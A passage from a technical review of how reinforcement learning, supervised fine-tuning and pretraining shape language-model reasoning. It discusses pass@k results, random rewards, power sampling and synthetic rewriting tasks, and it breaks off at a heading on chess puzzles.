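A model needs more than a readable layout to improve through reinforcement learning on a task that requires search. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Training ran for 250 steps with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

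Another language model counted four behaviors in the traces: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning, and its rise in accuracy coincided with more checking and backtracking. To test whether these behaviors caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example traces containing them and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then performed as well as Qwen or better.

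In Countdown, as in GSM8K, wrong content was harmless: traces with the habits but wrong solutions worked as well as traces with correct ones. Layout alone did not help in Countdown, and both empty traces and traces filled with placeholder text to the same length left Llama at about 30–35%. The two tasks probably differ because a grade-school problem can be solved step by step without backtracking, which the base model has already learned to do, whereas a Countdown player has to try combinations and drop those that fail. The form-only GSM8K traces also contained a sentence with a calculation, so they demonstrated slightly more than placeholder text does.

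When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common and subgoals and backward chaining less common. The formula for features of a trace predicts this if only checking and backtracking were more frequent in successes than in failures. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts ("8*35 is 280 which is too high") and just tried one combination after another. A count of checking phrases would miss that kind of checking.

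The four behaviors need not come from SFT. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that they had selected and rewritten to include the behaviors, and after reinforcement learning it matched Qwen. Training on control text with few of them led to only limited improvement.

### When the reward is weak

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that SFT on explicit reasoning traces is necessary, which appears to conflict with Misra's conclusion. They ran GRPO under three kinds of weak supervision. In one, the model trained on only eight questions. In another, up to 90% of the questions had a wrong reference answer. In the third, there were no reference answers, and the reward came from the model's own confidence or from agreement with its most common answer.

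Trained on eight mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach its maximum training reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 in that time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Once a model answers all eight questions correctly every time, GRPO gets no further training signal from them. Llama apparently memorized the answers before learning much that carried over to other problems.

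Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety is not the explanation. However, they more often lacked support for their answers. Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether each trace contained the information needed to justify the answer and was consistent with it. On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct responses passed than Qwen's. They call this measure faithfulness, but it is closer to consistency between the trace and the answer than to the answer's causal dependence on the trace, since nobody altered the traces to see whether the answers changed.

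The paper's claim that faithfulness predicts success is somewhat stronger than its results support. All the models scored high on faithfulness in science, and Qwen and Llama scored about the same on graph problems. Variety among the faithful responses was the measure that separated good from bad learners in all three domains. Yu and colleagues describe a similar dependence on the starting model, in which traces that affected the answer after training had also affected it before.

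Rahman and colleagues ran an intervention, which gives better evidence than these comparisons. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Base, with or without further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, and fine-tuned it on 43,500 questions. One version learned to write long reasoning traces and the other only final solutions. They then ran GRPO with eight questions, with 70% of the reference answers wrong, or with majority voting.

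| Before GRPO | Result under weak supervision |
|---|---|
| Final solutions only | no improvement, or a decline |
| Reasoning traces | modest gains with eight questions and majority voting, none with wrong reference answers |
| Extra pretraining, then final solutions | modest gains with wrong reference answers only |
| Extra pretraining, then reasoning traces | largest gains in all three settings |

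The final solutions probably included some working, because they had about a quarter as many training tokens as the traces. If so, the model that failed had also seen worked solutions, and the other model benefited from something else in the longer traces, perhaps the checking and backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues studied. Training on traces also raised faithfulness, but it changed so much else that the experiment can't show whether faithfulness was the cause.

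The conflict with Misra and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They compared right traces with wrong ones, while Rahman and colleagues compared traces with no traces and kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. The rewards also differed. Misra's models trained on 7,473 questions with correct reference answers. Few models could memorize all of those quickly, and a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so GRPO had many chances to make wrong steps rarer. With eight questions, a model can get full reward by memorizing the answers, even if its traces are bad. With mostly wrong reference answers, sound reasoning often goes unrewarded. In these last two cases, the reward does little to select good reasoning, so the model has to have it from the start.

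Even Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generalized reasonably with 512 or more questions, so "necessary" applies only to weak supervision, and only to one small model on mathematics. Neither group ran the experiment that would settle the matter, which is supervised fine-tuning on wrong traces followed by reinforcement learning with a weak reward.

### Good solutions that are rare

The starting model may already reason in a useful way, but so rarely that ordinary tests miss it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) explain how reinforcement learning makes such reasoning more common. Their main task is parity, which means finding the product of a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. Short training examples contain only the answer, while long ones show each intermediate product as the numbers are multiplied one at a time.

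In one experiment, small transformers were trained from scratch on examples, a share p of which were long. The models learned the long method quickly, but for lists of 50 numbers they never learned to give the product in one step. They wrote long, correct responses with probability p and otherwise guessed, which is right half the time. With p = 0.25, sampled accuracy was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

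When the model always picks its most probable next token, however, accuracy is only 50%. The most probable first token is the first number in the list, since every long response and half of the guesses start with it. The probability of continuing after that token is 2p/(1 + p), which exceeds one half only if p is above 1/3. Below that threshold, the model stops after one token and never uses the long method.

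Rejection fine-tuning shows the effect of a reward most simply. It keeps every long response but only half of the short ones, so the share of long responses becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The odds of a long response double in each round. If 25% of responses are long at the start, 40% are long after one round, which is enough to pass the threshold. Even a starting share of 1% passes it after six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model, with a reward that checks the whole chain. In their experiments with transformers, GRPO rewarding only the final answer also raised accuracy from chance to 100%, and responses grew from one token to 50.

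The model had already been using the method in a quarter of its samples, so the change looks like a sudden new ability only if one examines just the most probable response. The longer responses contain the calculation that makes the answer right, so the growth in length is also genuine, unlike the growth that GRPO's length bias can cause.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a method only if the starting model has already learned it. In a similar experiment on multiplication, models trained on seven-digit numbers with 10% long examples never learned the long method, and reinforcement learning did not help them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, in controlled pretraining experiments, models generalize to rare contexts after reinforcement learning only if pretraining included some minimal exposure to them.

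Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B base on GSM8K with the reasoning steps removed from 95% of the examples. GRPO, with a reward for correctness and format, quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on full traces. At that stage, the GRPO-trained model's responses resembled the few long examples that had kept their reasoning steps. Its accuracy then kept rising, and its later responses were unlike anything in the SFT data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect the model was by then drawing on its pretraining.

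### Rewards that carry no information

Pretraining must have contributed in Misra's experiment too, because when every SFT trace was wrong, the SFT data contained no valid reasoning for GRPO to amplify. One way to test how much a model brings to reinforcement learning is to remove the information from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extensive mathematical pretraining that scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

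| GRPO reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from the model using code in more of its responses. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, which it could not run, so it wrote the supposed output itself. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to 90% or more. Without any training, making the model begin its response by saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points. With the correct reward, the use of code also rose at first but later fell, as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. The correct reward therefore changed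 the reasoning in a way that the random reward did not, even though the two gains look similar.

Random rewards push the model in no particular direction on average, and Shao and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to clipping. With a clip setting of 0.2, a token sampled with probability 0.9 loses its downward push once its probability falls below 0.72. It never loses its upward push, because the upper limit, 1.2 × 0.9, is more than 1. Random pushes therefore favor tokens that were already likely. When the researchers switched clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

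*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this, arguing that Qwen had seen the test problems and that training helped it retrieve the answers. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated calculations. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The review treats the question as open and lists the strength of the starting model as a third explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports that explanation, using training data that it describes as free of contamination. Whatever the explanation, the effect is narrow. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the correct reward had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models.

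Memorized answers cannot account for everything, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. They took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Point in pretraining | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct reward | Mean gain, random reward |
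|---|---|---|---|
| Early (34 billion tokens) | low | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of general pretraining (3,896 billion) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into a final stage of selected data | 13.5% | large | 26.8 |

The last figure is unstable. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and at other points in the final stage the average effect of random rewards was as low as a loss of 11.8 points. The effect of the correct reward is better supported. The early model and the later one both did badly on the task, but only the later one could learn it from a reward. Two other versions both had 3.5% accuracy before training, but their best runs ended at 8.5% and 55%.

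Models with similarly low scores can therefore differ greatly in what they have already learned, which bears on the claim that reinforcement learning discovers function. Misra and colleagues used a smaller, fully pretrained model from the same family. GRPO may well have made that model's reasoning far more reliable, but the same reward had almost no effect on a model that had not yet learned enough to use it.

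## Which problems the trained model can solve that the starting model could not

On the sharpening view, reinforcement learning only makes the starting model's solutions more frequent, so pass@k should rise when k is small. When k is large, pass@k should stay level, because GRPO gets no signal from questions the model never answers correctly. It should fall instead if training also makes some rare solutions rarer.

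Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, prove that there is a limit to what such training can add. They work out the best model that training could produce with 0/1 rewards and a drift penalty with coefficient β. This model multiplies the starting model's probability for every correct response by the same factor, a = e^(1/β), and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. If the starting model answers a question correctly with probability Q, the optimal model does so with probability

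aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

When Q is zero, the result is zero too, however strong the reward.

In practice the theorem rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, the factor a is e^1000, or about 10^434, so a solution with a probability of one in a billion would become almost certain. Real training falls short of this because nobody can draw a billion rollouts to find the solution. The formula also never gives a value below Q, so it cannot explain why a trained model would stop solving problems that its starting model could solve.

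Ni and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to transform strings of characters. They pretrained the models on 67 million examples, then applied SFT on 2,000 examples and GRPO on 1,000. They varied how much of the pretraining data resembled the test problems, for example by adding three-step problems to the one- and two-step ones. GRPO helped on unfamiliar kinds of problems only when they overlapped substantially with what the model had already seen.

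### Where the pass@k curves cross

In 2024, Shao and colleagues used two benchmarks to compare their instruction-tuned DeepSeekMath model before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k and majority voting, which takes the most common of k answers. Yue and colleagues describe the trend as similar to the one they later found. Majority-vote accuracy can easily change while pass@k barely does. If 30% of a model's answers to a problem are right and 40% are the same wrong number, the majority vote is wrong. If training raises the 30% to 60%, the vote becomes right, but pass@64 is practically 1 both before and after.

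Yue and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale, mostly with models that other groups had released:

| Task | Starting models | Models after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B, 32B), Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO-32B |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder |
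| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | their own GRPO run |

Of these, only DeepCoder started from a model fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. The largest k was 128 for easier mathematics benchmarks such as MATH-500 and 1,024 for the competitions AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

In mathematics, the trained models solved more problems with one try per problem, but the starting models solved more once both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. The trained models Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B led their starting models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one try, but fell behind with more tries. Results were similar on programming and image problems. With many tries, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

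Their own training runs, which all started from Qwen2.5-7B, show a milder effect that grew with training. The GRPO run used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and the test set held another 821:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
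| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 mainly raised accuracy on the training problems, which suggests the model was fitting those problems while the range of problems it could solve narrowed. Three of the five other algorithms tested ended slightly above the starting model on test pass@256, and all six did on MATH-500. The paper's claim that starting models consistently do better at large k is therefore stronger than its own figures support.

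The trained model's output is less varied, which explains part of the decline in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

They also tested whether the starting model already assigned high probability to the trained model's responses. They measured this with perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so low perplexity means the model predicts the text well. They drew 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The starting model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was about as low as on the more predictable of its own responses.

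This evidence is weaker than it may seem. It covers only two problems, and perplexity is an average, so one improbable step may barely change it. In a 1,000-token trace, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet it makes the whole trace 10,000 times less likely. The test therefore shows that the trained model writes in a style to which the starting model assigns high probability, but not that the starting model would have made the decisive choices often enough to be useful.

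### How reliable the crossings are

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points of pass@k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested public models on larger sets and counted a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, with margins of error that hold for the whole curve at once. On a mixed set of 1,000 problems, all four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used fell behind their starting models at some k between 25 and 74. Only the 7B model met the stricter criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. These losses may still be real, because a set of 1,000 problems is often too small to confirm a loss of one or two points.

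The token limit can also create or hide a crossing of the curves, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. DeepScaleR-1.5B starts from a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from R1. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of the starting model's responses hit the limit, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but within the margin of error. At 32,000, where few responses hit the limit, they crossed by more than the margin of error.

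Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with 32,000 tokens, 128 responses per problem and 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. All four models had gone through SFT on R1 traces before reinforcement learning, so this is the two-stage pipeline itself:

| Model after reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Change in pass@128 (points) |
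|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 |

Only the two losses of about 2 points are statistically supported. The smaller models became much more reliable but could no longer solve a few problems they had solved before, while the larger ones became more reliable with no measurable loss.

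Liu, Diao and colleagues dispute the sharpening view in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve if it runs long enough and covers diverse domains. On these competition problems, the model they trained gained about 11 that its starting model had failed in all 128 tries, but lost 33 that the starting model had solved at least once. This result counts against their claim for competition mathematics but doesn't test it in other domains. Yang found a higher pass@1 and no supported loss in a smaller test on programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

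Some of those 33 losses must be due to chance, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128 produces no success in a fresh set of 128 tries about 37% of the time. But others are clearly real. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 tries. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. In an earlier test with a shorter token limit, ProRL had failed 22 problems that its starting model could solve, and 13 of them remained unsolved after 4,352 tries.

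On the lost problems, the trained models nearly always finished and stated an answer, and more than half of the time it was the same wrong one. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct trace by the starting model, it reached the right answer in only 17% of responses. Training had apparently reinforced a plausible but wrong line of reasoning. Most hard problems became easier or remained solvable, so the decline was not uniform.

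### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the starting model's probabilities, sharpening them directly should give the same result. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescales the results, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It needs no training or answer checker.

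Low-temperature sampling, a standard setting, does something similar one token at a time but can give quite different results. Suppose a model can start a solution with "Multiply", which leads to a single response of probability 0.4, or with "Add", which leads to two responses of probability 0.3 each. Low-temperature sampling compares the first words, 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴, and picks "Add" 84% of the time. Power sampling compares complete responses, 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, and picks "Multiply" 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favors a first step that leads to one very likely solution over one that leads to several less likely solutions.

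Exact power sampling would require a sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes part of a response, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, by a random rule designed so that, after enough rewrites, each version turns up as often as the fourth-power probabilities require. The program does this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, which costs nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Accuracy on MATH-500 was:

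| Starting model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen base models, power sampling recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain. More than half of the gain comes from low temperature alone. Phi is a poor comparison, because GRPO hardly improved it in mathematics and lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval by 4 and 6 points for the two Qwen models, but the GRPO training used only mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, power sampling matched the starting model's pass@k at large k, while GRPO's curve leveled off below it. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy with a faster approximation of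 the same distribution.

The result does not seem to extend to harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and compared it with power sampling from the untrained model. They used a fairly low temperature for ordinary sampling, which makes for a stricter baseline:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Most probable token each time | Power sampling | GRPO |
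|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

Here power sampling recovered less than a fifth of the gain on MATH-500 and did not reliably recover any of it on AIME. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it did worse than ordinary sampling on both AIME sets.

The approximation may explain part of the failure. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and ten rewrites per block probably explore very little of a long solution. The experiment therefore does not rule out that exact sharpening would work better. But so far, the evidence that sharpening can replace reinforcement learning comes from problems that the starting model already solves about half the time.

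### Fewer paths after reinforcement learning, more after SFT

SFT on solutions from a stronger model, often called distillation, affects pass@k differently from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues compared two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oat-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, showed the usual pattern of a higher pass@k than the starting model at small k and a lower one at large k. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above the starting model at every k. This is unsurprising, since R1's traces contain solutions that the smaller model might never have written.

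Those two models differ in more than the training method, so Yang trained both kinds from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four GRPO runs drew on 8,000 problems, and one SFT run used the 1,405 of them that had reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, GRPO with groups of eight raised pass@1 by 23 points, and SFT raised it by 12. On pass@k, all four GRPO models fell behind the starting model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems, while the SFT model still led it by 24. The SFT lead at k = 4,096 is statistically significant. The GRPO deficits there are within the margin of error, though one of the four GRPO models was significantly behind at smaller k.

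Pass@k counts solved problems but not the different ways of solving them. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, estimated the latter by drawing 256 responses per problem and grouping those whose wording was similar. They used public models of three sizes, and for the 1.5B models on AIME 2024 the average number of groups per problem was:

| Model | Groups of correct responses | Groups of incorrect responses |
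|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| SFT on R1 traces only | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 |

SFT increased the number of correct groups fivefold and left most of the incorrect groups in place. Reinforcement learning then removed nearly three quarters of the incorrect groups. It did not change the number of correct groups here, but it reduced that number from 14.4 to 7.0 on AIME 2025 and from 26.4 to 16.8 on AMC 2023.

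Some of the drop in incorrect groups follows from higher accuracy alone, because a more accurate model produces fewer incorrect responses to group. The drop in correct groups is more informative because it occurs even though the number of correct responses grows. However, the grouping compares the text of the responses, not their mathematical methods. If training makes a model start every solution with the same phrases and lay it out in the same way, the count falls even if the model could still use every method.

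Matsutani and colleagues also broke the responses into sentences and sorted sentences of similar meaning into 2,000 clusters. They made each cluster a point in a graph and linked two points whenever a sentence from one cluster directly followed a sentence from the other. They ranked the points by how often responses visited them, how many links they had, and how often they lay on the shortest route between two others. After reinforcement learning, these values fell about 2.5 times as steeply from the top of the ranking down, so visits, links and shortest routes were more concentrated in a few kinds of sentence. After SFT, the values fell at about a third of the original rate. The models trained with reinforcement learning appear to keep returning to the same few kinds of step, though the graph cannot show whether those steps are sound.

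### Adding solutions from outside

If GRPO cannot learn from problems on which every rollout fails, one remedy is to supply a few solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this in three rounds in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each round, they first measure how many tries the model needs to solve each training problem, up to 256. Next, they run SFT on 20 to 43 worked solutions written by a teacher model that the paper does not name. About half or more are for problems the model failed in all 256 tries, and the rest are for problems it solved only after more than 32. They then train the model with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

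The paper tests the method on five base, instruction-tuned and distilled models, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary GRPO lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Across the five models, the number of test problems unsolved in 256 tries fell from 538 to 350. Average pass@1 also rose, but the paper gives two different figures for some of the trained models. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, it reports 63.9% in the main results and 46.1% in the appendix.

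The teacher supplied between 60 and 103 solutions per model, including 80 for Qwen2.5-7B, which covered about 4% of its training problems. Cai and colleagues did not test the solutions without GRPO or the curriculum without the solutions, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the solutions. A small number can still matter, as the eight one-line examples in Misra's experiments showed. Since the teacher's solutions may contain methods that the model had never sampled, the result is evidence about a mixture of SFT and reinforcement learning rather than outcome reward alone.

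Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on long reasoning traces, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first try. A much smaller model trained on R1 traces solved 60% of the competition problems in Yang's test. Many responses probably ended before reaching a readable answer. If so, any training that taught the model to finish would also raise pass@256. Ordinary GRPO, without a teacher, raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

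### What a large k can establish

Guessing becomes a serious problem at the values of k where the curves cross. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve 64% of the problems in 1,024 tries. A model that gives many different answers benefits more from guessing than one that repeats itself. In Yang's controlled runs, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4. The starting model's lead at large k could therefore come partly from lucky guesses that the trained model no longer makes.

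Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading traces for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Of the six rarely solved problems they could judge for each model, the starting model had a correct trace for five and the trained model for four. So most of the rare successes were genuine, at least on these few problems. Some later work counts a try as a success only if both the answer and the trace are correct.

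A failure is harder to interpret than a success. If a model fails a problem on all 1,024 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Using fewer tries is even more misleading. When Yang used 256 tries per problem to predict the results for 4,096 tries, the predictions had the wrong sign for both the SFT model and one of the GRPO models, because 256 tries can hardly distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

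The practical value of a rare solution depends on whether anyone can recognize it. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a user with a reliable checker needs 1,000 tries on average to find the right answer. Without a checker, a user who asks once will almost never see it, and a majority vote will discard it. If training raises the success rate to 1 in 2, pass@k at a very large k hardly changes, but the average number of tries falls to two.

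## New procedures in tasks where every step can be checked

A pass@k curve shows whether a model solves a problem, but not how. If a trained model solves a competition problem that its starting model failed a thousand times, it may have found a new method or recovered a rare one from its pretraining data, and nobody can search those data well enough to tell which. In an artificial task, researchers generate the pretraining data themselves, and a program can classify every step of a trace as valid or invalid, and as familiar or new.

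### A grammar with known rules

Abdulsalam and colleagues built their symbol-rewriting task on a grammar of 20 letters. Each letter has one to three longer strings it can expand into, and no two letters share a string, so each string contracts back to only one letter. A miniature version has three rules: *a* expands to *bc*, *b* to *dff*, and *c* to *ae*.

They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, in which every step applied one rule. GRPO then trained it on a task with a goal, which was to contract a long string to a given letter. For example, the model could contract *dffae* to *a* in three steps: *dffae → bae → bc → a*. The program sorts the contractions in a trace into four kinds:

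| Kind | Example | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | *dff → b* | one rule |
| Macro | *bae → a* | *ae → c*, then *bc → a*, in one step |
| Parallel | *dffae → bc* | *dff → b* and *ae → c* at the same time |
| Spurious | *fae → c* | none |

The pretraining data contained only primitive steps. The reward was 1 if the trace had the right format and ended at the target letter. It did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar, so a trace full of spurious steps could earn full reward.

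The limit of 256 tokens per response determined the difficulty. At level 1, the shortest solution made of primitive steps fits within the limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps, and so on up to level 5. Training used levels 1 to 3.

With 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved 14 of 80 held-out problems, or 17.5%. Ten of the solved problems were at level 1, three at level 2 and one at level 3. The model failed all 32,768 tries at levels 4 and 5, the two hardest, so its average success rate there was probably below 1 in 10,000. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries.

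The zeros are partly a result of the token limit. At levels 4 and 5, a model that uses only primitive steps runs out of tokens before it reaches the target, however well it has learned the rules. The pretrained model might have solved some of these problems with a higher limit. It also failed six of the 16 problems at level 1, probably because its training data contained only random chains, with no target to reach. The traces are stronger evidence of a new procedure than the zeros are.

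### How the shortcuts appear

Early in training, successful traces consisted mainly of primitive contractions, and the model became better at using them. Macro steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive ones around iteration 12,500. Parallel steps became common later. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of its macro steps repeated ones from earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing learned shortcuts rather than finding a new one by chance for each problem.

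The formula for features of a trace explains why rewarding the final letter can have this effect. When the primitive solution is too long, almost every success contains a shortcut. Invalid shortcuts should be more common in failures, because they often produce a string that no longer contracts to the target.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then leveled off while GRPO kept improving. It also produced many non-primitive steps, but most were spurious. Both methods sampled from the current model, on the same kinds of problems and with the same group size, so outdated samples can't explain the gap, though they might in Chaudhry's experiment. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the gap to the failed rollouts, which only GRPO uses. The weighting of successes may also matter. In a group of four, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of 1.73 and each of three successes 0.58, whereas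 rejection fine-tuning weights all successes equally. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. When the pretraining chains seldom contained several contractions in a row, GRPO never reliably produced macros. In a control run, raising the overall share of contractions without making long runs of them as common helped little. The model evidently needed pretraining on sustained reduction before GRPO could train it to shorten the process.

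### The same effect in a pretrained language model

In the grammar, each macro is a fixed string that a model could memorize. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger, on the simplification of Boolean circuits. A circuit is a list of logic gates, such as

g₁ = B ⊕ B, g₂ = A ⊕ g₁

where ⊕ is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. B ⊕ B is always false, so g₂ equals A. A primitive solution eliminates one gate at a time, while a macro goes directly from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

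In this experiment, SFT first taught the model what the gates do, using arbitrary tokens for their names, and showed it how to eliminate single gates. GRPO then trained the model with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose primitive solution fits within the limit, but few of those with longer primitive solutions, even in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four harder levels, out of 40 at each level. Each of the 57 solutions contained at least one valid macro and no invalid steps.

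The names of the variables changed from problem to problem, so the model could not succeed by memorizing strings. The researchers also checked which general simplifications it had learned. SFT had demonstrated none of the following (∧ means "and", ∨ "or", ¬ "not"):

| Simplification | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses, out of circuits where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
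| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

In the first three, part of the expression has a constant value and drops out. The model extended this idea to a case that training had never required. The last one, absorption, works differently, and the model never used it. Absorption is a textbook law that Qwen3-4B must have encountered in pretraining, so GRPO probably taught the model one family of shortcuts rather than just reconnecting the new tokens to everything it knew about Boolean algebra.

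### Chess puzzles

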